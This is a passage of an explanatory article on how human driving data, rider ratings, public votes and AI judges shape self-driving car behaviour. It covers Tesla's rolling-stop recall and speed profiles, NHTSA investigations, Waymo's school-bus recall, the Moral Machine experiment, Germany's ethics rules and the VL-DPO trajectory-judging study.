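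A human auditor then checked 240 windows against video and recorded signals, and agreed with 93.0% of the labels. "Large headway" had the lowest agreement, at 84%. The auditor judged 21 of its labels right and 4 wrong, and could not decide on the other 5. If the undecided cases counted as failures, agreement would be 70%. "Close following" reached 93%, although it uses the same measurement. A short gap may be easier to recognise than a generous one, but with 30 windows per label the difference could be chance. The audit compared the software's labels with one person's judgement, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree.

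*DriveDNA* also found that the type of situation, the speed and the car model accounted for 29% to 60% of the variation in simple driving statistics. A company that labels someone's commute "aggressive" may therefore partly be describing these circumstances rather than the driver's style. Individual patterns remained after the researchers allowed for these influences, but knowing the driver reduced the error in predicting a car's motion over the next five seconds by only about 0.8%.

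### Following another car at 100 km/h

Personal styles settle disagreements between passengers, but other road users, such as the cyclist, still bear part of the risk. Designers respond that style may vary only within fixed safety limits. StyleDrive's scoring method, for example, applies the same safety checks to every style and adjusts only measures such as comfort. The project's *Poster StyleDrive* reports that ordinary PDMS barely distinguishes styles. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022) describes a cruise control that copies a driver's following habits but constrains the distance to the car ahead.

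Suppose three owners driving at 100 km/h prefer gaps of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.2 seconds to the car ahead (22, 42 and 61 metres). A car built for the average would give all three a gap of 1.5 seconds. If the car instead matched each owner's preference but kept a minimum gap of 1.2 seconds (33 metres), only the first owner would get a different gap from the one they prefer.

Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the automated car starts braking half a second later at only 6 m/s² because its tyres are worse. The car ahead stops after 48 metres and the automated car after 78, so the automated car needs a gap of at least 30 metres. With a 1.2-second gap, it stops with about 3 metres to spare. With a 0.8-second gap, it hits the car ahead at about 35 km/h. The first owner would arrive 0.4 seconds later with the safer gap, because the car travels at the speed of the traffic either way.

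The right minimum gap depends on tyres, brakes and weather. If the automated car could brake at only 5 m/s², it would need a gap of 43 metres, or just over 1.5 seconds. Engineers can calculate this minimum, but owners cannot judge it from how comfortable a gap feels.

Some published limits would not rule out the 0.8-second gap. A separate project, also called PersonaDrive (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), defined nine driving styles by combining three levels of urgency with three levels of comfort. A language model set the parameters for the trajectories, and 13 people matched the trajectories to the correct style 85.7% of the time. One of the project's data checks requires a time to collision of at least one second in every style.

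If both cars travel at 100 km/h, the gap isn't closing, so even a car 5 metres behind the other would pass the check. In the 0.8-second example, the time to collision falls below one second only 2.6 seconds after the car ahead starts braking. By then the automated car has been braking for about two seconds and can no longer avoid the crash. Lee and colleagues also don't always enforce the limit, because if repeated attempts at a scene fail the checks, they keep the best-scoring one.

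In *Drive My Way*, the safety threshold itself depends on what the passenger asks for. A passenger can say "I'm late for work", and the planner trains on a reward that reflects the request:

reward = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The language model GPT-5 proposes the threshold and the three weights based on the instruction and the scene. Aggressive instructions lead to a higher preferred speed and more weight on efficiency, which measures how closely the car keeps to that speed.

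Because the terms are added, speed can make up for lost safety. With invented weights of 0.3 for safety, 0.5 for efficiency and 0.2 for comfort, a smooth plan that drives at the preferred speed but fails the safety threshold gets a reward of 0.7. A smooth plan that meets the threshold but scores only 0.2 for efficiency gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, so training favours the first plan. A developer could prevent this by multiplying the whole reward by a fixed check on following distance, as PDMS does with collisions.

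## Tesla and Waymo: commercial cars tuned to human habits and customers' wishes

Tesla lets customers choose a driving style through several speed profiles for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, and it trains the system on video of people driving. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, and the company has deliberately made them more assertive. Neither company publishes its full training data or its instructions to the people who label it. Outsiders rely mostly on regulators' files, interviews and employees' accounts, which often show what a car did but not why.

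### The rolling stop

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because FSD Beta, the test version of the time, could pass a stop sign without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) contains Tesla's own account of the fault, which it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. A feature called "rolling stop" let the car go through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It worked only if:

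- the driver had enabled it in the FSD profile settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph
- the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla's engineers programmed this behaviour. The filing describes a function "designed" to work under fixed conditions, and behaviour that a network had learned from recordings would not have come with an exact speed limit and an on-off setting. Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, lists the same conditions.

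Customers' wishes played a part, because drivers chose the profile. APH Networks' *Tesla recalls over 54,000 models over FSD update that disobeys stop signs* quotes the description of one profile, which combined rolling stops with a smaller gap to the car ahead and more frequent lane changes. An owner who only wanted the car to change lanes more often got the rolling stops too, so choosing the profile was weak evidence of wanting rolling stops.

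Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that its chief executive, Elon Musk, responded to the recall by saying "there were no safety issues". The low speed partly supports his claim. A car travelling at 5.6 mph stops in less than 2 metres if it starts braking after half a second, at 6 m/s². But the feature relied on the car detecting everyone nearby. A full stop gives the sensors and the driver more time to find a cyclist they have missed, and it shows a pedestrian that the car is giving way.

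The rolling-stop feature had been in customers' cars since October 2020. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable it with a software update. This was easy because the feature was a separate function. Removing the same behaviour from a network that has learned it from people requires different training data or an extra rule.

### Copying the "five-star" driver

Tesla soon began to replace hand-written driving rules with such a network, as Isaacson (2023) describes in *AI for cars*, an extract from a biography of Musk. According to Teslarati, Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff compared the new planner to ChatGPT because it learns to mimic what human drivers did in complex situations.

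Tesla copied only some of its customers' driving. In the passage of the biography that Greenspun (2023) quotes, Shroff says the company used only recordings in which people had handled a situation well. Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched and graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and the videos that met this standard became the training data.

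Musk set the standard, and paid staff used it to grade customers' driving. The grades determined which drives were used as demonstrations. This method trains a network on accepted drives but gives it no examples marked as wrong, unlike DPO.

The standard favours passengers because they are the ones who rate Uber drivers. They may value a smooth ride and an early arrival, but they seldom know how a cyclist felt about being overtaken. Passing a parked van at speed also looks like good driving to a grader who watches a single recording in which nobody steps out.

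Sources disagree on how much video Tesla used at this stage. The passage Greenspun quotes says 10 million frames by early 2023, while Teslarati reports 10 million clips. Clips are more plausible, because 10 million frames at 30 frames a second is only about 93 hours of video from one camera.

A common habit, such as rolling through stop signs, is hard to filter out of training data. Isaacson reports that more than 95% of human drivers creep through stop signs instead of stopping completely, but does not say who measured this or how. Suppose 95 of every 100 clips show a rolling stop, and graders accept all the full stops. The table shows what remains in the training data if they reject some of the rolling stops.

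| Share of rolling stops that graders reject | Rolling stops among the accepted clips |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 16% |

Even if graders catch 19 out of 20 rolling stops, about half the drivers in the resulting training data still roll. Graders told only to pick good drivers would probably catch fewer, because a rolling stop at an empty junction looks competent and most graders probably do it themselves. Tesla had told its customers that later FSD Beta releases would not contain the rolling stop, so it had to prevent the network from learning it again. It could find examples of full stops and train the network on them more often, or keep a fixed rule that overrides the network at stop signs. The published accounts do not show which method it used.

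Isaacson also reports that Tesla judged progress by the miles a car drove without human intervention, and displayed the figure on screens like the score in a video game. This count can miss bad habits that drivers share, because they rarely intervene against them. If most drivers roll through stop signs, a car that does the same is not penalised, while a car that stops fully may annoy its driver into pressing the accelerator.

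### What annotators said they were told

Some of Tesla's labelers have said that managers told them to disregard signs that forbid U-turns or turning on a red light, so the system would not learn to obey them. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* reports that Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former employees who had labelled clips from customers' cars. Seven described a relaxed attitude to traffic rules, according to Quartz. One former worker thought the aim was for the car to drive like a human and not like "a robot that's just following the rules".

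A current employee in Buffalo gave a similar account in an essay summarised by Futurism. The instructions made the employee and some colleagues uncomfortable, and managers sometimes listened to their concerns. The videos came from owners who had agreed to share them and from Tesla's test drivers, according to *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024).

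These accounts are allegations by mostly anonymous workers, but several people described the same signs. Some of the instructions may have an innocent explanation, since workers could see clips from several countries in one session, and a sign may apply only to another lane or at certain hours. It is unclear from the accounts how many clips were affected or whether the labels reached a version of FSD that customers used. InsideEVs points out that the system has other safeguards, such as giving way to oncoming traffic.

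If the accounts are right, the labels reflected a company policy that some of the labelers disliked. Measuring agreement between labelers would not have revealed the problem, because people who all follow an instruction to ignore a sign will agree perfectly. The disagreements among Motional's online workers, by contrast, at least showed which scenes were contentious.

### From Chill to Mad Max

Tesla's customers can also ask for faster driving directly. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* lists the profiles Chill, Standard and Hurry, and describes a setting for the percentage by which the car may exceed the speed limit. Tesla added a profile called Mad Max on 16 October 2025, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). According to the release notes, it offers "higher speeds and more frequent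 lane changes than HURRY". Particle.news' *U.S. Auto Regulator Seeks Details on Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode* reports that the same update included a slower option called Sloth.

Owners soon posted videos of cars driving at 85 mph in a 65 mph zone and at 65 mph in a 35 mph zone. These videos show that the cars sped, but not how often, because people post the most striking drives. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and stressed that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). EVXL reports that Tesla had promoted the profile on social media as ideal for drivers running late, like the passenger in *Drive My Way* who is late for work.

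Suppose a driver sets the car to exceed a 35 mph limit by 20%, so it travels at 42 mph (68 km/h) and saves about 17 seconds per mile. A pedestrian then steps out 26 metres ahead, and the car starts braking half a second later at 7 m/s². It would have stopped just in time from 35 mph, but from 42 mph it is still moving at about 25 mph (40 km/h) when it reaches the pedestrian.

Tesla's speed profiles are a clear case of a car following a customer's stated preference. It is unclear from the public descriptions of the profiles whether Tesla also uses those choices as training data. The company could train one network on driving in several styles, or leave the network unchanged and adjust a speed limit in the surrounding software. In the second case, an owner's choice of the Mad Max profile would affect only that owner's car.

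### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD nine days before Mad Max came out. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In 18 complaints and one media report, a car failed to stay stopped at a red light, did not stop fully, or misread the signal. Six crash reports describe cars that drove into a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured people.

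The second group of incidents involved driving on the wrong side of the road. Cars entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines on a straight road, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. NHTSA is investigating whether drivers had enough warning to prevent this. The answer also affects any data collected from takeovers, because a driver with no time to react cannot provide a useful correction.

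Nothing in this document links the incidents to human preference data, and some details suggest other causes. At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. Drivers who run red lights usually roll through the junction or speed up to beat the light, so a car that stops and then sets off on red has more likely misread a signal than copied a human habit. Several incidents were also at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A general habit learned from drivers would not be concentrated at one junction unless drivers there behaved unusually.

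Learned habits are a more plausible explanation for some of the lane violations. People sometimes cross double yellow lines to get round obstacles, and NVIDIA's annotators accepted a driver who did so to pass a stopped truck. A network trained on such clips might cross the line when it shouldn't. But a car could also cross it because it had misjudged where the lane ran, and the complaints do not show which cause was responsible.

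By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) put 11 requests to Tesla, covering matters such as crash records, software changes and warnings to drivers. None is specifically about training videos, annotators' instructions or speed profiles. The agency does ask for the causes of the violations and a description of how the system responds to signals, so Tesla's answers may still include information about how the system was trained.

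Tesla was supposed to answer NHTSA by 19 January 2026. A week earlier, it told the agency that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). It also objected that answering three large requests in short succession was "unduly burdensome". The agency moved several deadlines to 23 February, then gave Tesla until 9 March to hand over videos and vehicle data, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). The agency next moved the deadline for an answer about software changes to 13 April (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) shows that the agency granted a further partial extension on 20 March. In September, the headline of Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still described 2.88 million Teslas as under investigation.

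This investigation is separate from one into how FSD performs in poor visibility, which NHTSA expanded to 3.2 million cars in March 2026, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026). Failures caused by sun or fog blinding a camera have little to do with people's driving preferences.

In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 in New Jersey ran a stop sign and hit a car that was turning left, killing that car's 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla had reported to the government that a driver-assistance system was engaged. It is unclear from the public record whether this was FSD or the simpler Autopilot. Police reported that the Tesla failed to stop, which could mean that the system never detected the sign. No evidence connects the crash to the recalled rolling-stop feature, to the videos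 Tesla chose for training or to the annotators' instructions.

### Why Waymo wanted more assertive cars

A car that never pushes forward can be a hazard too. The New York Times reported in 2015 that a test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009. It was waiting for the other cars to stop completely, but their drivers kept edging forward. A stuck car can hold up an ambulance, and a car that starts to pull out and then brakes may be hit from behind by a driver who expected it to go.

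Merging is another example. Suppose a car joins a road at 60 km/h when the traffic is travelling at 100 km/h, and the car behind it is 50 metres away. If neither changes speed, the following car closes the gap in 4.5 seconds. A more assertive merge at 90 km/h would give the following driver 18 seconds to react.

Waymo has made a similar case for its cars. David Margines, a product director, told the San Francisco Chronicle in 2025 that the company had expected a trade-off between assertiveness and safety but had not found one. He thinks an assertive car is easier for others to predict because it drives as they expect a person to drive. The same year, Chris Ludwick, a product manager, told the Wall Street Journal that the cars had to drive more assertively for the service to grow in San Francisco's busy traffic.

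Predictability is a good argument for assertive driving where other people expect the car to go, such as when its turn comes at a junction. Where they expect it to stop, assertive driving makes the car less predictable. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing relies on drivers to give way, and is worse off if a robotaxi starts to edge forward as some human drivers do.

Waymo's managers were defending a product decision, and their statements do not show what data led to the change. Rider ratings may have made the cars more assertive, but this is only an inference. Riders can rate their trips in Waymo's app, and the company would have good commercial reasons to act on complaints about slow or timid driving. The trajectory ratings in WOD-E2E are not evidence either way, because they came from paid raters rather than customers and were made for a research dataset.

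Electrek cites a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles, which found significantly lower crash rates than for human drivers. By February 2026 Waymo was providing 450,000 driverless rides a week in six cities. The study covers driving only up to January 2025, so it provides little evidence about changes made later that year. It also covers too few miles to show how often the cars kill people. Driving in the United States causes about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance in the study.

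### Passing school buses

A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still have a specific dangerous fault. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In late 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that failed to slow fully or stop for school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began a similar inquiry several months later, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

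In December 2025, Waymo issued a voluntary recall to correct its software. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said at the time that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but acknowledged that its cars should have behaved better around school buses.

The reports on the two inquiries contain no evidence that the push for assertiveness caused the cars to pass stopped school buses, although both became public in the same year. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, so a model could learn the fault from demonstrations. It could equally have failed to recognise the flashing lights, or classified the bus as finished unloading too early. Waymo could test whether the fault came from demonstrations by counting the training clips that show a driver passing a bus with its lights flashing, and checking whether removing them changes what the car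 does.

### Whom the ratings leave out

Rider feedback would have been a poor way to discover the school-bus problem. If a robotaxi illegally passed a school bus once in 100,000 rides and every other ride got five stars, even a one-star rating for each violation would lower the average only from 5 to 4.99996. Some passengers might still give five stars because they were looking at their phones or were glad not to wait, and the children and the bus driver cannot rate the trip.

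Ratings also omit people who have stopped using the service. Suppose 80 of 100 riders like the driving and 20 find it too aggressive. If 15 of those 20 go back to taxis, approval among riders rises from 80% to 94%, although the car drives as before. A developer who treats the increase as success will have even less reason to make the car gentler. Both figures also omit people who were too afraid to ever try a robotaxi.

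Tesla's sources have similar gaps. The videos come from Tesla owners who agreed to share them, and a pedestrian can appear in thousands of them without being asked about any. Tesla also loses the feedback it gets from driver takeovers when it moves from supervised cars to robotaxis. Its two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over when it drives too fast.

People outside the car can still complain to a regulator. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers about 1,000 cars and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

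The videos may show that the cars were too fast, but they don't show whether the cars had learned this from people. Many human drivers speed past schools, and graders may have accepted such clips. A car could also have missed the sign or failed to work out that the lower limit was in force. Claims Journal links to a report that a Belgian safety group found the supervised version of FSD often misreads speed limits. Tesla's logs could help separate these causes. If they showed that a car had registered the correct limit and still exceeded it, the next step would be to examine its speed settings and training data.

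NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a full investigation, a date Lambert (2026) calculates in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* from the 120-day limit for such petitions. A passenger can give feedback much sooner, by rating the same drive before getting out of the car.

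## The Moral Machine: public votes on unavoidable crashes

Ride ratings come only from passengers, but the Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, let anyone with an internet connection vote on how a self-driving car should behave. The votes covered only crashes in which somebody was certain to die.

### Thirteen dilemmas per session

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, collected between June 2016 and December 2017. Each dilemma shows a car that cannot save everyone, and the user clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

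Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include children, doctors, homeless people, criminals and pets. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 are split evenly among six contrasts: men versus women, young versus old, fit versus unfit, high versus low status, humans versus pets, and more versus fewer characters. The software also varies at random which group dies if the car does nothing, whether a group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

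This randomness lets the researchers isolate the effect of a single attribute. For age, they subtracted the share of elderly characters spared from the share of young characters spared, averaging over everything else in the scenes. The result, which they call the average marginal component effect, was 0.49. One of the two groups always survives, so users spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly about 25.5%. The average doesn't show how many users preferred to spare the young. It would be the same if 49% of users always spared the young and the rest ignored age.

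The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. However, users spared criminals less often than dogs. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who were crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people and women. The weakest preferences were for staying on course and for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by their nine preferences. Three clusters emerged:

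- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence, including France itself. Its preferences for the young, for women and for fit people were stronger, and its preference for humans over pets was weaker.

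Preferences also varied with local conditions. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. A carmaker that used the votes would therefore have to decide whether its cars should change their priorities when they cross a border.

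### Who voted

The voters were self-selected visitors to the site. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave their personal details, only 27% were women. Most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s.

Awad and colleagues checked how this imbalance affected the US results by reweighting respondents to match census survey data on gender, age, income and education. If women make up 27% of a sample but half the population, each woman's answers count about 1.9 times. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the preference between passengers and pedestrians. That is the only one of the nine preferences that directly concerns how to divide harm between a car's users and the people outside it.

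Reweighting can't correct for whatever led people to visit a website about self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues say their sample is arguably close to the tech-savvy people likely to adopt such cars early, and they warn policymakers against treating the data as the final word on what society wants.

### From votes to a decision rule

Three of the Moral Machine researchers also worked on a proposal to let the votes decide. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters. Their method has four steps:

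1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes.
2. A separate model for each voter learns how much weight that person gives to each of 23 features, such as the number of girls in a group or whether the group is crossing legally.
3. The developer averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In a dilemma, the car uses the average weights to score each outcome and picks the highest.

The model in step 2 resembles Bradley–Terry:

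P(voter prefers X to Z) = Φ( score of X − score of Z )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is S-shaped like the logistic function. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the rule as a last resort, for when the car cannot technically avoid the crash and the law does not settle what to do.

A made-up example with three voters shows what averaging can lose. Each voter gives 1 point per person spared and adds or subtracts points if the people spared are pedestrians. The last column shows whom the car would save under each set of weights if it had to kill either one pedestrian or one passenger.

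| Voter | Points per person spared | Extra points if pedestrians | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | +1 | Pedestrian |
| Ben | 1 | +1 | Pedestrian |
| Carla | 1 | −4 | Passenger |
| Average | 1 | −0.67 | Passenger |

With the average weights, saving the pedestrian scores 0.33 and saving the passenger scores 1, so the car saves the passenger, although two of the three voters wanted the opposite. If there were two pedestrians and one passenger, the scores would be 1.33 and 1, and the car would save the pedestrians. None of the three voters would make both of these choices. Anna and Ben would save the pedestrians both times, and Carla would save the passenger both times.

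Carla wins the first dilemma because her weight is large, but that may not mean she cares more. In this model, people get large weights when their answers are predictable. Anna's weights imply that she would save the pedestrian 84% of the time, while Carla's imply that she would save the passenger more than 99.99% of the time. Somebody who applies one rigid rule to every dilemma therefore gets more influence than somebody who wavers.

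Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two possible outcomes, and 95.1% when there were ten. However, this comparison treats the individual models as correct. Each model has 23 weights estimated from only about 14 answers, so very different weights can fit the same person's answers. In a simulation with only ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few, and point to later work that predicted voters' choices more accurately by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other people's answers also inform each voter's model.

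### What happens to a minority

A developer could remove Carla's advantage by scaling every voter's weights to the same overall size. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analysed this version for a population of two groups, where everyone within a group has the same views. It found that the minority wins a smaller fraction of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and that this fraction shrinks as the groups' views move apart.

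Their formulas imply that a minority of one third gets its way in about 30% of disputes if the two groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, but in only 16% if they disagree on five out of six. The share falls because, when the groups want nearly opposite things, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's, and the combined weights still point in nearly the same direction as the majority's own.

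The outcome is worse for the minority if people vote tactically. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always exaggerate its weights so that the average equals what it wants. Whenever tactical voting settles into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to an online game probably don't vote tactically, but an organised group might if it knew that carmakers would use the result.

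Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone votes honestly. Drawing one voter at random and using that person's weights gives each group its fair share of influence on average, and nobody gains by lying. But this method leaves a decision about who dies to chance, and economists have long considered it unattractive. Feffer and colleagues suggest that people with conflicting values may need to discuss them as well as vote.

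### An option to treat everyone equally

The Moral Machine did not let participants decline to choose between a man and a woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered, using 2,352 people in samples chosen to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group a car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

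When respondents had to pick one group, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues object to the wording. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third spoke only of treating lives equally. They point out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore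 gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The result changed for lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after voting, had adjusted sliders to show how much each attribute should matter. Most users still favoured the young, but the most common position for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier votes, which may have influenced where people left it, but the pattern was similar among people who had moved the relevant slider.

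The two research teams therefore agree on more than their exchange suggests. With either method, most people choose equal treatment of men and women, and of rich and poor, when they have that option. A car programmed to follow the forced choices would discriminate by status in a way that many of the voters reject.

They still disagree about age. Moral Machine users spared the young more often than the old by 49 percentage points. If 80% of them had ignored age, that gap could not have exceeded 20 points. The disagreement may come from the samples, or people may endorse equality as a policy but still save the child when they see the picture. A developer would have to decide which answer counts as the preference.

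### Germany's rule against personal features

Even a perfect poll might be the wrong way to decide what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that measuring a car's decisions against the votes uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. But Noothigattu and colleagues argue that philosophers have not agreed on those facts, so an approximation that society accepts is the best available.

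In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules, some of which match the Moral Machine votes and some of which contradict them. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and two carmakers' executives.

| Choice | Moral Machine votes | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Strongly for humans | Humans come first |
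| More people or fewer | Strongly for more | Programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" |
| Young or old | Strongly for the young | No distinction allowed |
| Men or women, fit or unfit | For women and the fit | No distinction allowed |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Slightly for pedestrians | People who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people |

The commission also doubted that anyone could program such decisions in advance. It argued that a real dilemma depends on the specific situation, and that a court can excuse a driver's choice afterwards without making it a general rule. It was uneasy about a programmer or the state deciding for a person whether they should die.

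German law has since adopted part of this position. The federal government's bill on driverless cars, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), barred accident-avoidance systems from weighing human lives by personal characteristics. The act took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021). *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, confirms the ban but notes that the law does not explicitly forbid counting how many people are at risk.

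Noothigattu and colleagues' model could not comply in its current form, because most of its 23 features count people by age, sex, build or occupation. A legal version would need new weights for the remaining features, such as the number of people and whether they are inside the car.

Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow the public, but they predict a strong backlash if a car sacrifices a child under an age-blind rule. Bigman and Gray's results make that less certain, since most of their participants favoured such a rule. People may still react differently to a real death than to a survey question.

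### Certain deaths and ordinary risks

The dilemmas also assume information that no real car has. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that it is technologically unrealistic to treat their characters' ages and fates as 100% certain. The German commission noted in 2017 that no car had the information to forecast a crash's consequences reliably. A camera image is often enough to tell a child from an adult, but not to tell whether somebody is a doctor, and no sensor can establish that a swerve will kill exactly three passengers.

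Such situations may also be very rare. Awad and colleagues say their frequency is extremely hard to estimate, because drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They argue that society needs an agreed rule however rare the cases are. The commission put prevention first and wanted developers to avoid dilemmas through better sensors and brakes, limits on where the cars operate, and defensive driving.

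Awad and colleagues have a better defence in their observation that cars also divide up risk when harm is merely possible. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist while traffic approaches in the other lane. With invented figures, the injuries per million passes might be:

| Position of the car | Cyclists injured | People in cars injured |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 3 | 1 |
| Half a metre further out | 1 | 2 |

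Moving out reduces the total from four injuries to three but doubles the injuries to people in cars. Every overtaking car divides risk among road users in some way, even if its developer never thought about it, and a model trained on human driving copies how drivers divide it.

The Moral Machine's votes are little help in choosing between these positions. None of its 20 characters is a cyclist, and voters' weak preference for pedestrians over passengers comes from choices in which someone was certain to die. The commission gives clearer guidance. It wants cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which favours the outer position, or waiting behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear.

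Waiting, like slowing down for the parked van, avoids nearly all of the risk and adds a few seconds to the trip. The Moral Machine included no question about how many seconds users would give up to make a death less likely.

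## Replacing or overruling human labels with AI judges and safety checks

Human judgements of driving are expensive to collect and often unreliable, so some developers use software for part of the judging. An AI model can choose the better trajectory in place of a rater, or a program can calculate whether a trajectory is safe and override human examples and preferences.

### A vision-language model picks one trajectory in twelve

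*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google vision-language model, to choose trajectories for a driving model to learn from. Five of the six authors worked at Waymo. For each scene, the driving model proposes 12 trajectories. Gemini receives front camera views from the present and the preceding four seconds, a top-down drawing of each trajectory, and the car's speed and route. The prompt sets out seven steps, from describing the scene and listing hazards to naming the best trajectory.

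The team pairs Gemini's choice with each of the other 11 trajectories and trains the driving model on these pairs with the DPO loss. The car does not need Gemini to drive. Gemini does not rank the trajectories it rejects, so all 11 pairs come from one judgement. One pair is wrong if Gemini picks the second-best trajectory, and all 11 are wrong if it picks the worst.

The table shows the results on Waymo's rater feedback score (RFS) and on ADE, measured here from the raters' favourite trajectory.

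| Training | RFS | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7.293 | 3.112 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.443 | 3.790 m |
| Imitation of the raters' favourite | 7.845 | 3.075 m |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.014 | 2.669 m |
| Imitation, then Gemini's pairs | 8.164 | 2.876 m |

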